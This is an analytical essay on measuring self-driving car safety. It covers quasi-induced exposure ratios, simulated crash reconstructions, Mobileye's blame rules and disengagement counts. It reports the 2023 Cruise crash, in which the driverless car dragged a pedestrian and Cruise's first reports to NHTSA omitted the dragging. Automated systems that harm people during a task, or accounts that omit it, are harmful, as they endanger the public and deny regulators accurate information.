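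### The defenders' replies

Defenders of the method reply that mileage is a poor standard for judging it. Busy local streets usually involve more conflicts per mile than freeways, so a group that makes short urban trips can have a high crash rate per mile without driving badly. Gomes-Franco and colleagues call this "low mileage bias" and note that it particularly affects older drivers. Quasi-induced exposure counts innocent drivers where crashes happen, so their numbers automatically reflect these differences.

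Jiang also argues that mileage can misstate exposure because it ignores time on the road. If one driver covers 10 miles at 30 mph and another covers 20 miles at 60 mph, both spend 20 minutes on the road, so a dangerous driver has the same amount of time to run into either. Yet the second driver has twice the exposure when it is measured by mileage. Mileage data can also be unreliable. For a comparison with crash data, Jiang took mileage by age and sex from a 2001 national survey that had a 41% response rate and asked people to estimate their own annual driving.

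These are good reasons not to treat every disagreement with mileage as a failure of the method. But if the number of innocent drivers reflects time or conflicts instead of distance, the ratio measures risk per hour or per conflict and can't be compared directly with crashes per million miles. The replies also don't explain the result from the Kentucky diaries. If older drivers met unusually many conflicts per mile, their share of innocent drivers should have been higher than their share of the mileage, but it was less than half as large.

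Comparing quasi-induced exposure with mileage tests nothing if the method's defenders count agreement as support and blame mileage for any disagreement. The Michigan licensing change is better evidence because the direction of the change in exposure was known in advance.

Jiang summarises more modest advice from Lyles and colleagues (1994), who recommend the method when relative rates are enough, the crash data can be cleaned, and the mix of innocent drivers is stable regardless of who hits them. They advise against it when the sample is small or there is reason to think the innocent drivers are a biased sample. This advice doesn't solve the problem of defensive skill, which is less serious when the groups are similarly good at avoiding others' mistakes. Comparing drivers on the same roads at the same hours also removes many of the differences in where and when each group drives.

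### A version for driver-assistance technology

Researchers who study driver assistance often use a version of the method that doesn't require deciding who was at fault. Automatic emergency braking should stop a car from hitting the one ahead, but should have little effect on whether the car is hit from behind. So in rear-end crashes, researchers can treat the striking vehicles as cases and the struck vehicles as controls. They can then use the share of struck vehicles that have the technology to estimate its share of the traffic.

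Davis, Stern and colleagues applied this method in *Estimating the Safety Effects of Automated Vehicle Technologies* to 2020 rear-end crashes on interstates around Minneapolis and Saint Paul. They classed vehicles with front-end damage as striking and those with rear-end damage as struck. Records of which cars had emergency braking were incomplete, so they used a statistical model that allowed for mistakes in identifying the equipped cars.

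Equipped cars made up an estimated 16% of the traffic. They ran into the vehicle ahead at 0.196 times the rate of unequipped cars (95% interval 0.118 to 0.304), a reduction of about 80%. At that ratio, equipped cars would make up about 4% of the striking vehicles.

Earlier studies found reductions of between 34% and 49%, so this result needs checking. One possible bias is that cars with emergency braking stop more abruptly and get hit from behind more often, which would inflate their estimated share of traffic and make the technology look more effective than it is. But this could explain the whole gap only if equipped cars got hit from behind about 2.6 to 3.4 times as often per mile as unequipped ones, which seems unlikely.

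The age of the cars is a more plausible explanation. The earlier studies compared vehicles from a limited range of model years, while the Minnesota model's only explanatory variable is whether the car has emergency braking. Equipped cars are generally newer, and they may have better brakes, other safety features and more careful owners. The model's estimate for emergency braking would include the effects of all of these. Davis and colleagues say they are trying to replicate the result with data from other years.

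### Responsibility studies of medicines

Medical researchers use similar reasoning to study whether medicines make people drive worse. Orriols, Gbaguidi and colleagues (2019), in *Trends in benzodiazepine anxiolytics and z-hypnotics use among French drivers*, linked French police records to prescription data for drivers in injury crashes from 2005 to 2015. They compared the share of the 97,936 responsible drivers who had been taking these medicines with the share of the 103,522 non-responsible drivers who had been taking them.

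One method determines responsibility by scoring each driver's circumstances instead of relying on citations. It considers factors including the road, the vehicle, the type of crash and the difficulty of the driving task, and scores each from 1 (conditions favoured safe driving) to 4 (conditions made it hard). Drivers with a total below 15 count as responsible because their circumstances gave them little excuse for crashing. Because it scores each driver separately, the method does not require exactly one responsible driver per crash.

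For benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, the odds ratio was 1.42 (95% interval 1.24 to 1.62) at the start of the period and 1.27 (1.09 to 1.47) at the end. The drivers not responsible for their crashes are again the measure of exposure. If sedatives also make people slower to avoid other drivers' mistakes, more users will appear in that group, and the odds ratio will understate the danger of driving on sedatives.

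## Does quasi-induced exposure still work when one driver is an AI?

Because quasi-induced exposure needs no mileage data, it could in principle measure the safety of every robotaxi company, including those that keep their mileage private. Jang tried this with rear-end crashes, dividing the number of times driverless cars struck another vehicle by the number of times they were struck. The ratio was 0.121 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23), so driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times that someone hit them from behind. For human drivers, the ratio was exactly 1.

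If being hit from behind is a fair measure of how much a car drives, the AI hits the vehicle ahead about 88% less often than human drivers do. But an AI may brake, stop and keep its distance very differently from a person, which can affect how often it is hit.

### How firm is the result?

Jang used reports from 2021 to 2024 from all companies that file under the Standing General Order (SGO). The main result covers only serious driverless crashes, and Jang treated any tow as a sign of severity. The human figure comes from the Crash Report Sampling System, a national sample of police-reported crashes. Jang took each car's role from the recorded points of contact instead of the language model's answers, because those answers were less reliable and would have made the AI look even better.

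Other ways of selecting the crashes give similar results. The ratio ranges from 0.077 to 0.150 across Jang's definitions of a reportable crash, some of which ignore whether the AI's car was towed. It is 0.114 (0.02 to 0.23) if only crashes with the operator type marked "None" count as driverless.

Without Waymo, the ratio is 0.143 (0.00 to 0.45). This figure matters most for a method meant to cover companies with no published mileage, but it is also the least reliable. Only 50 driverless crashes from other companies met the main severity standard, and only some of those were rear-end crashes. Most of the 50 probably involved Cruise, which stopped driverless operation in October 2023, so the figure is weak evidence about Waymo's current competitors.

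### Why the human ratio is 1

When one human driver rear-ends another, the crash adds one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle to the human count, so the two totals must be equal. In the human data that Teoh and colleagues used, two-vehicle rear-end crashes involved 96,452 of each. If everyone drove twice as carelessly, both numbers might double, but the ratio would still be 1.

The human ratio can differ slightly from 1. In a pile-up, a car in the middle can both hit another car and be hit. A crash with a robotaxi adds only one vehicle to the human count, so if people hit robotaxis more often than robotaxis hit them, the human ratio rises a little above 1. This effect is still very small because there are so few robotaxis on the road.

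The ratio of 1 is an average for all human drivers, and some groups can be well above or below it. Sober, attentive drivers would probably have a ratio below 1 too, so the AI's low ratio doesn't show that it drives better than they do.

### What the AI's ratio measures

Suppose the AI hits the vehicle ahead s times per mile and is hit from behind r times per mile. Call the human rates s_H and r_H. Since the human rates are equal, dividing s by one and r by the other leaves the AI's ratio unchanged:

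s / r = (s / s_H) / (r / r_H)

The numerator of the fraction on the right is the AI's relative striking rate, which researchers want to know, and the denominator is its relative struck rate. Jang's ratio equals the relative striking rate only if the AI is hit from behind as often per mile as a human driver. If the AI is hit half as often, the ratio is twice the true figure and understates the AI's advantage, while if it is hit twice as often, the ratio is half the true figure and overstates it.

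This assumption nearly holds for automatic emergency braking. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), a joint project of carmakers and NHTSA, tested it with odometer readings from 8.6 million vehicles and police-reported crashes from 16 states. *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) found that cars with emergency braking hit the vehicle ahead 50% less often per mile than cars without it. Quasi-induced exposure gave a reduction of 48%.

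The formula predicts roughly this small difference. Equipped cars were hit from behind 6% less often per mile (95% confidence interval 1% to 10%), and dividing 0.50 by 0.94 gives 0.53, a 47% reduction. The 6% is uncertain, because the interval widened to include no difference when PARTS analysed vehicles individually instead of in groups.

Emergency braking is an easy case for quasi-induced exposure because a person still does nearly all the driving. The method needs a type of crash that researchers can identify in the data and that rises in the same proportion to exposure for AI and human drivers. An AI that does all the driving could change the frequency of every type of crash, so Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues call the method "likely ill-suited" to automated driving in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*. Their objection is sound,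 although they all work for Waymo, which publishes its mileage and benefits from comparisons that use it.

### A check against Waymo's mileage

Because Waymo publishes its mileage, researchers can use its crashes to test the method. In the study by Teoh and colleagues, Waymo's driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead twice and were hit from behind 13 times in two-vehicle crashes. Without mileage, the ratio of striking to struck crashes is 2/13, or 0.15. With mileage, the relative striking rate is 0.09 and the relative struck rate is 0.60, and their ratio is also 0.15.

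The method therefore estimates a reduction of 85%, compared with 91% using mileage, so it understates the AI's advantage per mile. Waymo's cars may avoid some rear-end crashes by slowing gently or leaving themselves room to move forward, which is the problem of defensive skill described earlier.

However, the evidence that Waymo's cars are hit less often is weak, because the confidence interval for the relative struck rate (0.35 to 1.03) just includes no difference. Waymo's cars were hit 13 times, compared with about 22 expected at the human rate. The researchers excluded 209 front-to-rear crashes, across all companies, as too minor for a person to have reported. Keeping about nine more in which a Waymo car was hit could have removed the difference.

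In Waymo's more recent injury data, the struck rate appears closer to the human one. If Jang's ratio applied to the fleet's 88 front-to-rear injury crashes up to June 2026, the cars would have been hit about 78 times and hit another vehicle about 10 times. Human drivers would be expected to have about 85 crashes in each role. Waymo's relative struck rate would be 0.93 and its relative striking rate 0.11. But the expected number includes an allowance for unreported human crashes, and without that allowance the relative struck rate would be about 1.4.

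When the two methods disagree, the better figure depends on why Waymo's cars are hit less often. They may spend more time on slow, quiet streets, where there are fewer serious rear-end crashes of any kind. In that case, the low struck rate would correctly reflect fewer opportunities to crash, and 0.15 would be a fairer measure of their driving than the mileage figure of 0.09. If they are hit less often because they drive defensively, 0.09 is better. The crash counts alone can't show which explanation is right.

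### Does the AI provoke rear-end crashes?

The more serious worry is that an AI gets hit from behind because of how it drives. If it brakes abruptly for a shadow, or stops where a person would have kept going, the driver behind may run into it. Each such crash raises the AI's struck count and lowers its ratio, so the AI looks better at avoiding the vehicle ahead. This happens even when the AI is not to blame, for example when it makes a full legal stop where most people roll through and surprises the driver behind.

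This would have to happen very often to explain Jang's result. If the AI were no better than human drivers at avoiding the vehicle ahead, it would have to be hit from behind about 8.3 times as often per mile as they are to produce a ratio of 0.121. At the upper end of Jang's interval, 0.23, it would still have to be hit 4.3 times as often.

Early test cars came close to that. *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates* (Goodall, 2021) used California's crash and mileage reports from 2014 to early 2020. Cars driving themselves were hit from behind 17.2 times per million miles, 4.8 times the human drivers' rate of 3.6. The human figure came from a study that put cameras and sensors in the cars of more than 3,500 drivers, so it included light bumps that nobody would have reported.

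Much of that gap reflects where the cars were tested. Human drivers were hit from behind 7.6 times per million miles in business and industrial areas and 6.6 times in dense urban areas, though the urban figure is based on very few crashes. The test cars as a group were hit about 2.3 to 2.6 times as often as these drivers. Waymo's cars, tested mostly around suburban Mountain View, were hit 10.4 times per million miles, and the confidence interval for that rate overlaps the interval for human drivers in business and industrial areas. Cruise's cars, tested mostly in downtown San Francisco, were hit 43.6 times per million miles.

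Goodall also separated cars that were stopped at the moment of impact from those that were moving:

| Hit from behind, per million miles | Stopped | Moving |
|---|---|---|
| Automated test cars | 8.9 | 8.4 |
| Human drivers, business and industrial areas | 1.8 | 6.5 |
| Human drivers, dense urban areas | 0.0 | 6.9 |

Almost all the excess is among stopped cars. Goodall concludes that if the AI's behaviour contributed, when and where it stopped is a more likely cause than how hard it braked. This is plausible, but a car that brakes sharply and stops a second before impact also counts as stopped. Test cars may also have stopped more often per mile because they drove in heavier traffic.

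*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) gives more detail about a smaller set of crashes. It covers 14 real rear-end collisions and two that simulations predicted would have happened if a test driver had not intervened. The other vehicle hit the Waymo in 15 of the 16. In eight of the real collisions, the Waymo had stopped or was slowing gradually for traffic controls or traffic ahead. This is some evidence against abrupt braking as the explanation, though it comes from Waymo itself and leaves the other collisions unexplained.

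Other early studies are harder to use. *Divergent Effects of Factors on Crashes under Autonomous and Conventional Driving Modes* (2021) found that deceleration raised by 49% the odds that a crash in automated mode was a rear-end crash. The authors suggest that the people behind could not react in time when an automated car slowed suddenly. But the figure compares rear-end crashes with other crashes, not with miles driven, and any car that slows is more exposed to the one behind. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* (Favarò and colleagues, 2017) reported that test cars were hit from behind about twice as often as conventional cars. That figure is based on each type's share of all crashes, so it could partly reflect how seldom the test cars crashed in other ways.

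These early results don't carry over directly to driverless operation. The test cars had human supervisors, and 18 of the 122 rear-end hits Goodall counted came just after control had passed to a supervisor. The counts also included the lightest contacts, while Jang's main result excludes most of these. An AI could be bumped lightly many times and still be hit hard less often than human drivers. But the early rates show that a struck rate well above the human one is possible.

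### Evidence from driverless crashes

Jang checked for provoked crashes by looking at whether the AI's car was stationary at impact. In several types of crash other than rear-end crashes, it was stationary far more often than a human-driven car in the same position: 65% against 6% in same-direction sideswipes, and 42% against 5% when one vehicle turned into another's path. In rear-end crashes, the AI's car was stationary 52% of the time and the human-driven car 65%. Jang concludes that the data do not show that the AI's driving style biases the rear-end ratio.

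That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the AI's cars were moving in 48% of these crashes, compared with 35% for human-driven cars, and hard braking could produce that difference. These percentages also don't measure how often cars are hit per mile. If the AI were hit 0.60 times as often per mile as human drivers, as in Waymo's mileage data, it would be hit while moving about 0.8 times as often as a human driver, and while stationary about half as often. But if it were hit as often overall as a human driver, it would be hit while moving about 35% more often. The pattern is therefore reassuring only when combined with mileage data, which Jang's method was meant to make unnecessary.

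Teoh and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because they judged who contributed to each crash. In their sample of 53 front-to-rear crashes, the AI's car hit the vehicle ahead in 3, but they judged it to be at least possibly the main cause of 7. It may therefore have been the main cause of at least 4 crashes in which it did not hit the vehicle ahead.

The same counts also allow a version of the method based on responsibility, which is closer to the original. Dividing crashes by who hit whom gives the AI a ratio of 3/50, or 0.06. Dividing them by who was mainly responsible gives 7/46, or 0.15. The human ratio is still 1 if every crash has one main contributor. Blaming the AI for the crashes it may have provoked makes its ratio two and a half times as high, but still far below 1. Some of these crashes involved test drivers, and the companies wrote the accounts, so the true number of provoked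 crashes could be higher.

The evidence makes it unlikely that provoked crashes account for Waymo's low ratio, but it doesn't rule this out for other companies. A new fleet that braked erratically could have a ratio as low as Waymo's, and nobody could tell the difference from the two counts alone.

### Crashes the ratio leaves out

Rear-end crashes are a minority even of Waymo's crashes. Of the 64 that Teoh and colleagues judged possibly reportable, 15 were the rear-end crashes in the mileage check and 23 were T-bone or angle crashes. Extending the ratio to T-bone and angle crashes would be risky, because in several such crash types Waymo's cars are stationary at impact much more often than human-driven ones, which suggests that they stop where people keep moving. If a car stops halfway through a turn and is then hit, it would count as struck, and so as evidence of exposure, even though its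 stopping may have caused the crash.

A single-vehicle crash has no struck vehicle, so it can't enter the ratio. Leaving these crashes out hides a strength of Waymo's driverless cars, which had 85% fewer of them per mile than human drivers. But it also leaves out a large share of the crashes the AI may have caused. Across all companies, the AI was at least possibly the main cause of 7 of 12 possibly reportable single-vehicle crashes, compared with 15 of 127 two-vehicle ones.

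Crashes with pedestrians are missing too. An AI could start hitting twice as many pedestrians without any change in its rear-end ratio. Crash rates per mile don't yet give a firm answer either. Waymo had only one possibly reportable pedestrian crash in the IIHS data, and the confidence interval for the rate ratio runs from 0.03 to 1.69.

The ratio also misses any part the AI plays in crashes where nothing touches its car. Suppose a robotaxi stops abruptly, the driver behind it stops in time, and a third driver hits the second car. The crash adds one vehicle to the human striking total and one to the human struck total. It adds nothing to the AI's totals, even if the robotaxi's braking started it.

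### When AI cars meet one another

The AI's ratio will also rise as AI cars become common, even if their driving doesn't change. Suppose an AI hits the vehicle ahead a tenth as often per mile as a human driver, and every car is equally likely to be hit.

| AI share of traffic | AI ratio | Human ratio | AI ratio ÷ human ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.18 | 1.8 | 0.10 |
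| 90% | 0.53 | 5.3 | 0.10 |
| 100% | 1.0 | – | – |

With fewer careless drivers to hit it, the AI is struck less often, so its ratio rises. The human ratio rises for the same reason. When every car is driven by an AI, the AI's ratio must be 1, just as the human ratio is now.

A researcher who kept comparing the AI with a fixed human baseline of 1 would conclude that the AI was getting worse. Dividing the AI's ratio by the human ratio in the same traffic corrects this, as long as the human count includes crashes with AI cars. The correction has to use local data, because robotaxis cluster in a few districts and will meet each other there long before they are common nationally. It also fails if AI cars are much more or less likely to hit each other than to hit human-driven cars, since the drivers being compared would no longer face the same risk of being hit.

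### Two rates instead of one ratio

Reporting the striking and struck rates separately would resolve much of the uncertainty. The three imaginary fleets below have the same ratio, 0.12, but very different safety records. In every column, 1 is the human rate per mile.

| Fleet | Hits the vehicle ahead | Is hit from behind | All rear-end involvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
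| C | 0.36 | 3.00 | 1.68 |

Fleet A resembles Waymo in the IIHS data. Fleet C also hits the vehicle ahead much less often than human drivers do, but it is in 68% more rear-end crashes. A regulator would want to know why so many people run into it, but could not detect the problem from the ratio alone.

Calculating separate rates requires mileage data. Scanlon and colleagues urge every company to publish its mileage, whether or not the government requires it. Waymo has published detailed mileage since late 2024, with downloadable figures broken down by small map areas. Researchers can use these to compare how often Waymo's cars and human drivers are struck per mile in the same districts, which would help to separate the effect of quiet streets from the effect of defensive driving.

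When a company doesn't publish mileage, researchers might measure exposure better by counting only crashes in which someone hit an AI car already waiting at a red light. Human drivers have to wait there too, and a car that has been still for several seconds has done little to surprise the driver behind. This would exclude most crashes that the AI car provoked, but the human data would need the same restriction, and police reports seldom record how long a car had been waiting.

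## If a person created the danger, should the AI answer for failing to avoid the crash?

A driver who never causes a crash can still have more crashes than one who sometimes does. Suppose two drivers travel the same distance and each meet 20 dangerous moves by other people, any of which will lead to a crash unless the driver avoids it. The first driver never causes a crash but avoids only 80% of these, and so has 4 crashes. The second avoids 95% but also causes 1 crash, and so has 2. An at-fault count favours the first driver, who crashes twice as often. Other people cause most of the crashes involving Waymo's cars, so the AI's skill at coping with their mistakes matters a great deal.

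Safety engineers use the term "conflict" for a situation in which someone must act to prevent a crash. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) calls the party that makes the first unexpected move the initiator and the party that has to react the responder. If a driver turns left across oncoming traffic, the turning driver is usually the initiator and the oncoming driver the responder. These roles don't settle who was at fault. The oncoming driver may have been speeding, and a robotaxi can be an initiator without breaking any rule if it stops legally where nobody expects it to.

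A responder can prevent the crash at two stages. Before any emergency, a driver can slow down near a blind spot or leave a longer gap, which Scanlon and colleagues call conflict avoidance. Once the emergency has begun, the driver can brake or swerve hard, which they call collision avoidance. A driver with excellent reflexes may still be bad at conflict avoidance. Courts once asked the narrower question of which party had the last clear chance to prevent the crash.

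### Rerunning a fatal crash

To estimate what an AI would have done in a driver's place, researchers can rebuild a real crash and put the AI into it. Scanlon and colleagues did this for fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix where Waymo operates. Their counterfactual reconstruction had six steps:

1. An outside engineering firm worked out how each party had moved before the crash, using whatever police reports, photographs, witness statements and vehicle data were available. The firm did not know that the work was for Waymo.
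2. The researchers decided who was the initiator and who was the responder.
3. They replaced one human driver with the simulated AI, starting well before the danger appeared so that the AI could drive at its own speed.
4. They adjusted the timing so that the two parties would still collide if neither reacted. Otherwise, an AI that kept to the speed limit might miss the crash just by arriving later.
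5. They ran the simulation with the AI free to react and the other party fixed on its course. They ran each case five times and kept the worst result.
6. They compared the result with the original crash.

Chandler had 107 fatal crashes in those ten years. The researchers dropped crashes with missing records and those on roads with speed limits above 45 mph. They also could not put the AI in the place of a pedestrian, a motorcyclist or a heavy truck. That left 72 crashes and 91 drivers to replace, 52 of them initiators and 39 responders.

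The AI, running Waymo's software of February 2021, avoided all 52 crashes as initiator and 32 of the 39 (82%) as responder. It avoided 20 of those 32 without having to brake or swerve hard. Of the seven it didn't avoid, four became less severe. In the other three, another vehicle rear-ended the AI's car, just as it had rear-ended the human's.

The perfect score as initiator is less impressive than it looks, because human drivers had made all the mistakes in the sample. They had run red lights, drifted out of their lanes or turned across traffic without a large enough gap, for example, and software that obeys signals and stays in its lane won't repeat those mistakes. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that the sample could not include mistakes only an AI would make.

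The 82% has a different selection problem. Every human responder in the sample had failed to prevent a fatal crash, because those who braked in time never entered the records. Suppose ordinary drivers avoid 95 of every 100 such conflicts and crash in the other 5 because of a moment's inattention. If a researcher reran those 5 with another ordinary driver, that driver would probably avoid most of them, despite being no better than the original drivers. Since almost any replacement would look good in this comparison, a fairer test puts a standard human driver through the same crashes as the AI.

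### An attentive human in the same position

Waymo's standard driver is NIEON, a model of an unimpaired human who is watching the conflict. It starts to react once enough evidence has built up that events are not going as expected, then brakes, or brakes and swerves, about as hard as people do in real near-crashes. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a consistently attentive driver "that does not exist in the human population".

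They applied NIEON to the 16 Chandler conflicts in which the AI needed to brake or swerve hard. The AI avoided 12 of the crashes and NIEON avoided 10. Compared with the original crashes, the AI cut the estimated risk of serious injury by 93% and NIEON cut it by 84%, so the remaining risk with the AI was less than half that with NIEON. The AI did better mainly because it reacted sooner. But a difference of two crashes in one suburb is too small to generalise from.

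NIEON also tests only how well the AI responds to a conflict, not whether it drove safely beforehand. Until the conflict begins, the model copies the AI's own driving, including its speed. An AI that approached every blind corner too fast could therefore still beat the benchmark by reacting faster. In one of the Chandler crashes, the original driver was travelling just below the speed limit when someone turned left across the road. NIEON copied the AI's speed, which was the limit itself, and had a slightly higher injury risk than the real driver. Waymo (2022) nevertheless uses the NIEON comparison, among other tests, to evaluate new software releases.

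In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced ReD ("Reference Driver"), a successor to NIEON developed with Delft University of Technology. Waymo says ReD can also model how a competent driver anticipates risks and stays out of conflicts, which would fill the gap in NIEON. But the three main tests of the model were all emergencies, and none involved a pedestrian. In *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) tested it on a vehicle ahead that brakes, an oncoming vehicle that crosses into the driver's lane, and a vehicle that turns into the driver's path. In the turning scenario, which they had not used to tune the model, its median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of people's.

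Someone also has to decide how good the standard driver should be. In one version of the oncoming-vehicle test, with no clear escape route, most human participants crashed, and the model crashed in 82% of runs. When the researchers let the model consider ten times as many manoeuvres, its crash rate fell to 52%. An AI that crashed in that test would seem more excusable if it were judged against the original model than against the one that considered more manoeuvres.

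### What the simulations leave out

In both Chandler studies, Waymo tested its own software in its own simulator. The outside firm's blind reconstructions guard against bias in the rebuilt crashes, but not in the AI's simulated performance. Most of the reconstructions also left out surrounding traffic, which could have blocked the AI's view or its escape route. Scanlon and colleagues note that the AI avoided some of the intersection crashes by small margins, so slightly different conditions could have changed the result.

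Another weakness is that the simulation assumes the other party's course stays fixed. Scanlon and colleagues call this assumption generally conservative, because real drivers often brake or swerve before impact, which would make a crash easier to avoid. But the other driver's reaction can also make a crash harder to avoid. In one simulated head-on conflict, the AI braked and let the oncoming vehicle pass in front of it. If the oncoming driver had braked too, that vehicle might have stopped in the AI's path.

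Researchers still often make this assumption. Schumann and colleagues do, and so does *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025). *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes CrashSim, a newer program that generates crashes in which people notice the risk and react before impact. It reproduces the stages of real crashes more closely than competing methods. This should make tests more realistic, but no simulation can establish what a particular driver would have done.

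### Mobileye's rules for blame

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), from the driving-technology company Mobileye, sets out mathematical rules for what drivers owe each other, rather than modelling a human. If everyone followed these rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), there would be no collisions. If a crash happens anyway, the party that broke the rules is to blame.

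The best-known rule sets the minimum gap to the vehicle ahead. It allows for a bad case in which the front vehicle brakes as hard as it can, while the rear vehicle speeds up until its driver responds and then brakes only moderately:

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles, and ρ is the rear driver's response time. The rear vehicle accelerates at a rate of at most a during that time and then brakes at b_min or harder. The front vehicle brakes at no more than b_max. The first two terms are the distance the rear vehicle covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front vehicle's braking distance. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

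Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 15 metres per second, or about 34 mph. For illustration, let the response time be 0.5 seconds, a be 2 m/s², b_min be 4 m/s² and b_max be 8 m/s²:

d = 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.1 ≈ 26 metres

If b_min is 4 m/s², a driver following at 20 metres is too close and under RSS would be to blame for running into the vehicle ahead. If b_min is 6 m/s², the required gap falls to about 15 metres and the same driver is following the rule. Although the formula is exact, whether the driver is to blame depends on values that someone has to choose, such as b_min.

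*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that the same-lane rules prevent collisions. The proof applies only where its assumptions hold, and a car on ice, for example, may not be able to brake at the assumed rate, b_min.

The main objection to using RSS as a measure of safety is that software can satisfy a blame rule and still allow avoidable harm. The gap rule lets the front vehicle brake at up to b_max for any reason. If an AI brakes hard for a plastic bag and the driver behind hits it, only the driver has broken the rule. A company that cares only about blame has no reason to make the AI brake more gently.

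RSS partly answers this with two further rules. Drivers must take care where their view is limited, and they must avoid a crash if they can do so without causing another. These rules are closer to what people expect of a good driver, but they also depend on assumed numbers, such as how fast a hidden pedestrian might run into the road. If the assumed speed were low, the AI could drive faster past parked cars and still be blameless under RSS if it hit a child.

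### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles, which suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later.

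The human driver created the danger for the Cruise car, even if the woman shared responsibility for the first collision by crossing against the signal. The AI had very little time to avoid hitting her. A careful human might have held back because she was still in the road ahead, but would hardly have expected her to land in front of the car.

The dragging was different because the AI had already stopped and only had to stay where it was. In its recall notice to NHTSA, Cruise said the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and tried to move out of traffic. A careful human would have known the car had hit someone and got out to look. The AI was the responder in the collision, but it initiated the dragging, which IIHS says probably injured the woman further.

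The AI should answer for what it does after an impact, whoever caused the impact. In the Cruise crash, an analyst who asked only who started it would blame the human driver and miss the AI's worst mistake, which was dragging the pedestrian. A model like NIEON wouldn't capture the dragging either, because it tests reactions before impact. Anyone who relied on Cruise's first reports to NHTSA would also miss it, because those reports left it out.

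### The child near a school in Santa Monica

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents in the US, is examining a Waymo crash in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. Its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives preliminary findings but no probable cause. At about 8:30 a.m., an empty Waymo that had just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school turned into a side street. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one, ran between it and the SUV in front, and crossed into the Waymo's path. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph. It braked but hit her, and she reported minor injuries.

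The girl was the initiator because her sudden crossing created the conflict. Police said she had crossed away from the crosswalk and the crossing guard, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026). Calling her the initiator describes her role in the crash and doesn't mean that a nine-year-old should bear the blame.

Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the AI detected her as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before hitting her. It also says that, according to its model, a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. If both figures are right, the AI's quick reaction made a real difference, because a car at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the kinetic energy it has at 14.

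Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, objects in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that this comparison starts too late. Koopman takes Waymo's model to be something like NIEON, which would approach the queue at the AI's own 17 mph. Koopman argues that a careful and competent human would have been more cautious before the girl came into view, because it is normal for children to appear between vehicles at school drop-off. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Koopman adds that such a driver might have taken another route.

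A rough calculation from Waymo's own rounded figures suggests that driving 2 mph slower could have prevented the collision. Braking equally hard over the same distance takes the same amount off the square of a car's speed. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph takes off 17² − 6² = 253. At 15 mph, the square of the speed is only 225, so the same braking would have stopped the car before it reached her.

The Waymo was within the 25 mph limit, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet before where it hit her. A human with slower reactions would have needed to drive more slowly than the AI to stop in time, and it isn't certain that most careful drivers would have. The NTSB has footage from a school surveillance camera, which might show how fast other drivers passed the queue that morning.

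The AI did well in this crash if it has to answer only for its reactions. If it also has to answer for how it approached the danger, as a careful human would, its speed counts against it even though the girl ran out. NHTSA addresses the approach in its *ODI Resume* (2026), the notice that opened its own investigation, where it asks whether the Waymo "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time.

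## What do disengagements and supervised driving reveal?

When an AI driver makes a dangerous mistake during testing, a human in the driver's seat can often take over before the car hits anything. For more than ten years, California made companies count these takeovers, and journalists used the counts to rank the companies. In April 2026 the state dropped the requirement, after companies persuaded it that the counts had little to do with safety.

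Takeovers attracted attention because crashes are too rare to judge a new fleet by. California's Department of Motor Vehicles now requires a company to test cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver before testing them without one (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). At the national rate of 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, an average human driver would have about 0.17 crashes over that distance, and a fleet twice as dangerous would still probably have none.

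### Miles per disengagement

A disengagement is a switch from automated to human control during testing, made by the system or by the test driver. California's rule covered switches made after the technology failed or when safety required the test driver to take over immediately. Each company reported its mileage and disengagements yearly, including the cause and road type for each disengagement. These figures give the average number of miles driven per disengagement.

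This became a ranking because dozens of companies published the two numbers in the same form every year, and little else that outsiders could compare. In the reports for 2019, Baidu ranked ahead of Waymo, with 18,050 miles per disengagement to 13,219. But Baidu had only 6 disengagements in about 108,000 miles, while Waymo had 110 in 1.45 million. With so few events, Baidu's underlying figure could plausibly have been anywhere from about 8,000 to 49,000 miles. That range includes Waymo's figure, so these reports are not enough to rank the two companies.

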